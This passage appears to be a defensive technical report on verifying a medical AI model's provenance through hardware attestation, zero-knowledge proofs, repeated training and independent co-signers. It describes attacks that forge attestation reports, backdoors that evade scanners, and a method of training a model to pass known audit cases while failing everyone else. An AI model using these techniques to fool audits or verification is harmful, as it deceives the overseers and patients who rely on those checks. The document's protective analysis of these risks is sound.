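When the hospital verifies the signature, it trusts that the signer is honest. It can test the model on its own cases, repeat Alder's published tests and run a scanner, and these checks may reveal an honest mistake. To limit the damage from a backdoor they miss, the hospital can block the model's access to patient records and prescribing systems that the model doesn't need. That protection works for all four versions of Alder.

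Alder knows whether its managers are lying, but even if they are honest, it may not know about problems with its data or staff. It can keep records of every dataset and training run, require two people to approve changes to training code, and let outsiders search the model for backdoors before release.

Outside researchers can scan any model whose weights are public, and may find a fault months after the hospital has started using it. They are more likely to find a stranger's crude poisoning than a backdoor that a skilled developer has tested against their tools. They can rarely show that a fault was deliberate without documents or a witness from inside the company.

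An auditor with access to Alder's computers and staff can check the signed claims against the training records, provided the records are genuine. To rely less on Alder's word, the auditor would need evidence from the hardware, a cryptographic proof of the training, or a repeat of the training.

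## Hardware attestation, proofs and repeated training as checks on the signer

An auditor can compare Alder's signed claims with its training records, but still has to trust the records. Four kinds of evidence make the auditor less dependent on them. A processor can sign a statement of what it is running, Alder can supply a mathematical proof that it did a computation correctly, someone else can repeat the training, and outside parties can examine the model and sign their own findings.

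Some of this evidence also helps people who use a model online and have no files to hash. Suppose the fictional company Larch runs Alder's model on its own servers and sells access to the hospital. Larch could save money by running a smaller model, and without this evidence the hospital would have to trust Larch's claim that the answers come from the model Alder signed.

### A statement signed by the processor

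A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer's memory that the processor isolates and encrypts, so that even the operating system can't read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. The processor can also sign an attestation report, which describes the software the virtual machine started with. Larch could use one like this:

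1. Larch starts a protected virtual machine containing a small loading program. The processor hashes the program, and the result is the program's measurement.
2. The program verifies `model.sig`, hashes the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. It also generates a key pair for its connection with the hospital.
3. The program requests a report. The processor puts in the measurement, the version of its own firmware (its built-in software) and a hash, supplied by the program, of Alder's manifest and the connection's public key. It signs the report with an attestation key that it derives from a secret in the chip.
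4. The GPU signs a similar report about its own state.
5. The hospital follows the certificates for both reports up to the chip makers' roots and compares the measurement with the one it expects. It then sends questions only over a connection that uses the reported key.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same combination of processor and GPU reports and adds that the GPU releases its session keys only after the reports pass.

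This lets someone who never holds the files rely less on Assumption 1, that the signed files are the model that runs. It could also support part of Assumption 7. If Alder trained inside such an environment, the report could contain hashes of the dataset, the training program and the finished weights, and an auditor would not have to take Alder's word for which data it used. *PAL*M* (2026) uses Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU to attest properties of large generative models.

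Tests on the H100 in 2024 found a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most language-model queries. Most of the work is writing a loading program that outsiders can read and rebuild, because the hospital needs an independent way to learn the right measurement. If it copies the measurement from Larch's website, Larch can publish the measurement of a program that skips the signature check.

The hospital also has to trust more than before. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists AMD, AMD's firmware, the cryptography and whoever physically hosts the machine. In a cloud, the host is usually the company that runs the virtual machines. The hospital therefore doesn't have to trust Larch's administrators, but it does have to trust Larch not to open the server and tamper with the hardware. The primer also notes that attestation shows which code the machine loaded, not whether the code is correct.

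### Cheap physical attacks

Trust in the host matters because physical attacks have become cheap. Recent ones use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, summarise their attack TEE.fail, which became public in October 2025. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. Chuang's team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

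The attack works because server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same bytes, so an observer who can't decrypt anything can still tell when a value repeats. When Intel's software signs a report, it fills a table with numbers and then reads entries chosen by a secret number that it uses only once. The attacker records the encrypted table and sees which entries the software reads, which reveals the secret number. That number and one signature are enough to compute the signing key, as with r in Ed25519 (Assumption 2).

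Chuang and colleagues took the key from a fully updated machine, which let them sign attestation reports for software running without protection. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, which let them pass GPU attestation while running unprotected. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that a forged report with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

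*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can also interfere with memory without reading it. The attack uses a board that makes the memory module discard a write and hides the error from the processor. The old data still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot tell that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the effect on AMD's system was more limited, the board costs under $200, and a simple software update can't fix the problem.

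Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside what their products defend against, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for the October attack. The position is defensible for a data centre with guards and cameras, but much less so for a small company that keeps its servers in a rented room.

### Software attacks

Attackers don't always need physical access to the machine. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys from a secret seed, in a way meant to keep a break in old firmware from affecting new firmware. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly and gives the firmware only the result, using fewer hashes for newer versions. In simplified form, version 5 receives the seed hashed 250 times and version 6 receives it hashed 249 times. Version 6 can compute version 5's value with one more hash, but version 5 can't reverse the hash to get version 6's value.

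Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. They got their own code running on old firmware through a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. They could then reach the seed because the chip protected its security-critical storage against reading but not properly against writing. With the seed, they could sign reports that claimed any firmware version, including the newest. Milan is the first generation with SEV-SNP, and the result does not show that newer chips have the same fault.

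XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP. It redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass even though the chip has not set up important protections. The attacker can then read and change protected memory or forge reports. Such attacks are more troubling than interposers because a dishonest administrator could carry them out, and SEV-SNP is meant to defend against dishonest administrators.

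An attacker can also divert the connection to the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection, and none prevented this attack. The hospital could verify a genuine server and still send its data to another machine. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

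### A certificate for the machine's owner

Physical attacks require access to the machine, so a verifier can check who looks after it. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation running a data centre sign a certificate for each processor's unique number. The hospital checks the ordinary report, reads the processor's number from it or from the chip maker's certificates, and looks for the same number in the organisation's certificate. A key stolen from a machine outside the data centre fails this test, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's number, which the organisation has not certified.

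In Sakurai's tests on Intel's systems, the extra check took about five milliseconds. But it adds another certificate authority, with the problems described under Assumption 4. Sakurai also excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

That exclusion limits how far attestation can check a signer. If Alder trains its model on its own servers, it can open one, attach an interposer and forge the report on its training. Attestation is a strong check on Alder's honesty only if an independent company holds the computers.

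### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It doesn't depend on who holds the computer. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, list three requirements:

- *Completeness*: an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier.
- *Knowledge soundness*: a prover who convinces the verifier must actually hold the evidence, here a model with the stated property, except with a small chance of error.
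- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing about that evidence beyond the fact that it exists.

The prover also needs a commitment, which works like a hash with added randomness. Alder computes com = Commit(model; ρ), where ρ is a random string, and publishes com. Nobody can work out the model from com, and Alder can't later present a different model that matches it. Larch could then prove which model it runs:

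1. Alder signs com for the model it has released and gives Larch the model and ρ.
2. The hospital sends Larch a question x.
3. Larch returns the answer y with a proof that it knows a model and a ρ such that com = Commit(model; ρ) and the model gives y for x.
4. The hospital's program checks the proof against com.

Checking can be much cheaper than computing, as a trick for matrix multiplication, the bulk of a neural network's work, shows. Suppose Larch claims that A × B = C for three large tables of numbers. The hospital picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far fewer steps than multiplying A by B. Take

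A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), C = (19 22 / 43 50),

with a slash between rows. For r = (1, 1), B × r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). C × r is also (41, 93). If Larch had changed the 43 to 44, C × r would be (41, 94) and the check would fail. The hospital would miss this error only if the first number in r happened to be 0, which is very unlikely if it draws from a large range. Proof systems extend such random checks to the whole network and replace the tables with commitments.

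Generating these proofs is slow. In 2024 zkLLM proved a complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A GPU takes about a second or less to do the run, so proving was very roughly a thousand times slower. In 2025 zkPyTorch reported a proving time of 150 seconds for each token that a Llama 3 model produced. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 12.5 hours to prove. Larch could use proofs for occasional spot checks, but not for every question.

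Proofs of training are further from practical use. A 2024 system called Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Alder's model has 70 billion parameters, 7,000 times as many.

For online services, proofs weaken Assumption 1 without requiring trust in a chip maker or a host. A proof of training would also support Alder's claims about its data under Assumption 7. The hospital instead has to trust the mathematics of the proof system and the program that checks the proof, and that program can have faults like those in Sigstore's libraries. The hospital must also make sure that Alder proves the statement the hospital cares about.

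### A correct proof and a bad model

Luck and colleagues show that what a proof establishes can be far from what it was meant to establish. They study audits in which a company keeps its model and training data secret but proves to an auditor that the model is accurate or fair. Their example is an insurer that uses a model to approve or deny claims. The auditor sends a set of test cases, the insurer commits to its model, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the committed model gets, say, 95 per cent of the cases right. Customers later receive proofs that the decisions on their claims came from the same model.

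The insurer can defeat these checks if it sees the test cases before it commits. It can build training data in which those cases have correct answers and similar cases have wrong ones, then train the model honestly on this data. The model learns the test cases as exceptions and denies almost everybody else's claims. Every proof is still correct, including any proof that the training followed the agreed procedure.

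The main experiments used decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no splits, on six standard datasets. The audit sets had 1,000 cases each, or 500 for the smallest dataset. In one attack, a model scored over 99 per cent in the audit and under 30 per cent on fresh cases from the same population, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50 per cent. In another attack, a model treated men and women almost identically in the audit and almost as differently as possible afterwards.

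Comparing the training data with the audit data didn't reliably expose the fraud, because the attacker could add copies of the audit cases until standard statistical tests found no difference. In another attack, on proofs that training protected people's privacy, the trainer doesn't need to know any audit cases. It duplicates the records of the people it wants to expose, which breaks the assumption that each record appears once.

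Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes. Three were vulnerable, three withstood the attack, and three would be vulnerable if the auditor used public test data, which their descriptions allow.

The remedy is to have the company commit to the model before the auditor draws the test cases. This also gives the auditor a measurable guarantee. Let t be the highest error rate the auditor wants to allow, n the number of fresh cases and δ a margin. The auditor accepts a model whose measured error is at most t + δ, and the chance of accepting one whose true error is above t + 2δ is at most

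2e^(−2nδ²).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, this is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. If t is 5 per cent, the auditor accepts a measured error of up to 7 per cent and can be confident that the true error is at most 9 per cent.

The auditor needs fresh cases for each audit because the company usually learns the old ones. The proof that the attack succeeds covers only decision trees, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

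Tests on fresh cases measure how the model behaves on typical inputs, so they can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one input in a billion contains the trigger, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it.

### Training the model again

Anyone with Alder's data, code and settings could train the model again and compare the result with the signed weights, but two training runs with the same recipe usually give different weights. This kind of check can work well for ordinary software, because a careful build gives the same bytes each time.

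Part of the difference comes from deliberate randomness, since training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. Alder can remove this part by recording the seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs and between GPU models. Each training step starts from the previous result, so tiny differences grow.

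A checker could accept weights that are close but not identical, but a tolerance wide enough for accidental differences may also admit a small deliberate change. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh instead made runs match exactly on three different NVIDIA GPUs. Their program calculates in higher precision than it stores and records how it rounded borderline results, so that another machine can round them the same way. They repeated the training of an image model and of the larger GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. Alder's model is about 600 times as large as GPT-2.

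If training can be reproduced exactly, two parties can settle a dispute over a run without a judge repeating all of it. Both save a hash of the weights after every step. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the half where the difference began, and so on. For a million steps, about 20 comparisons find the first disagreement, and the judge repeats only that step.

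Checking a model by repeating its training means someone has to pay for a second run. Meta reported using 6.4 million GPU hours to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so a repeat would cost about $13 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Few customers or auditors could pay that much, though they might be able to repeat a short final stage of fine-tuning from a signed base model.

Checking a training log takes less computation. Alder saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data it used in between, and an auditor repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the training. If the log has 1,000 stretches and Alder cheated in 10 of them, an auditor who repeats 50 does about 5 per cent of the original work and has a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one dishonest stretch. Jia and colleagues proposed such logs in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. Within a year or so,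 other researchers showed how to construct convincing false logs with much less computation than training takes, so a log that passes is not conclusive evidence of honest training.

Repeated training would catch an employee who secretly altered Alder's run, or someone who swapped the weights before signing (Assumptions 3 and 7). It would not catch poisoned data, because the second run would learn the same backdoor from the same documents. It would also miss a backdoor that a dishonest Alder hid in its random numbers (Assumption 7) if the checker reused them. To prevent this, Alder could commit to its data and code first and then take the seed from a public source that it can't influence. The checker also has to trust its own software and hardware, and a second run would not detect a tampered training library that both runs used.

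### Independent co-signers

Outside parties can sign statements about Alder's model, identified by its manifest's hash, with their own keys.

| Who signs | What the party signs | A fault that could mislead several of them at once |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilder | "I repeated this conversion or training and got the same hashes" | The same tampered library or poisoned dataset |
| Auditor | "Alder's records support its claims" | The same false records, supplied by Alder |
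| Evaluator | "This model reached this score on my test" | The same public test, or the same scanner |

*Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version of this for fairness. Activists, journalists, expert witnesses and others each collect their own test cases, looking for different faults, and some keep their cases secret from the developer. The provider signs its predictions so it can't later deny them. Secret tests prevent the fraud that Luck and colleagues describe, as long as the answers don't leak.

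Suppose a model contains a backdoor and each of three evaluators has a 40 per cent chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. If they all run the same scanner on the same prompts, then when one misses it the others probably will too, and the chance stays near 40 per cent. Their signatures don't show whether the checks were independent.

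Two evaluators' failures are independent only if knowing that one missed the fault doesn't make it more likely that the other did. To meet this condition, evaluators would need different test data, tools and computers, and staff who don't depend on Alder for information or income. Even then, their failures would be partly related, because some backdoors are hard for everyone to find.

Alder could also choose which results to publish. If it quietly asks ten evaluators, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of missing the backdoor, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least two will miss it, and Alder can publish those two reports. If the hospital had named two evaluators in advance, the chance of both missing it would be 16 per cent. The hospital's policy should therefore name the co-signers rather than only require a certain number of them.

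Co-signing reduces reliance on Assumption 7, and a rebuilder who works from separate copies of the files also helps protect against a stolen key. The recurring work ranges from a few hours of computing for an automated test to months of staff time for an audit. Assumptions 3, 4 and 6 also apply to each co-signer, because each has a key to protect, an identity to certify and a signature that the hospital must recognise.

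### Is trust removed or moved?

Each kind of evidence replaces some of Alder's or Larch's word with something else.

| Evidence | What the hospital no longer has to take on that word | What it relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Which program and model the machine loaded | The chip maker's keys, and whoever holds the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the answer or score came from the committed model | Mathematics, and the checking program |
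| Repeated training | That the recipe produced these weights | The person who repeated it, and the shared tools and data |
| Co-signers | That the model passed an outside test or audit | The co-signers' competence, honesty and independence |

Proofs come closest to removing the need for trust, because the hospital can check one on its own computer without relying on any company's promise. But a proof establishes only one narrow fact, and producing one currently takes too much computation for routine use on large models. Repeating the training also removes some of the need for trust, but few organisations can afford it. An organisation that relies on someone else's repetition has to trust that party instead.

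Attestation and co-signing mostly shift the hospital's trust to another party. This is worthwhile if that party has less reason than Alder to deceive the hospital, or if Alder would have to conspire with it. A chip maker probably has no interest in Alder's backdoor. But thousands of services rely on the same few chip makers, so one processor flaw can undermine all of those services' attestation reports at once, much as a theft at Fulcio would affect every Sigstore user.

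Attestation, proofs and repeated training runs can confirm that Alder trained on the dataset it named, but the hospital still needs people to judge whether that dataset was fit for a medical model.
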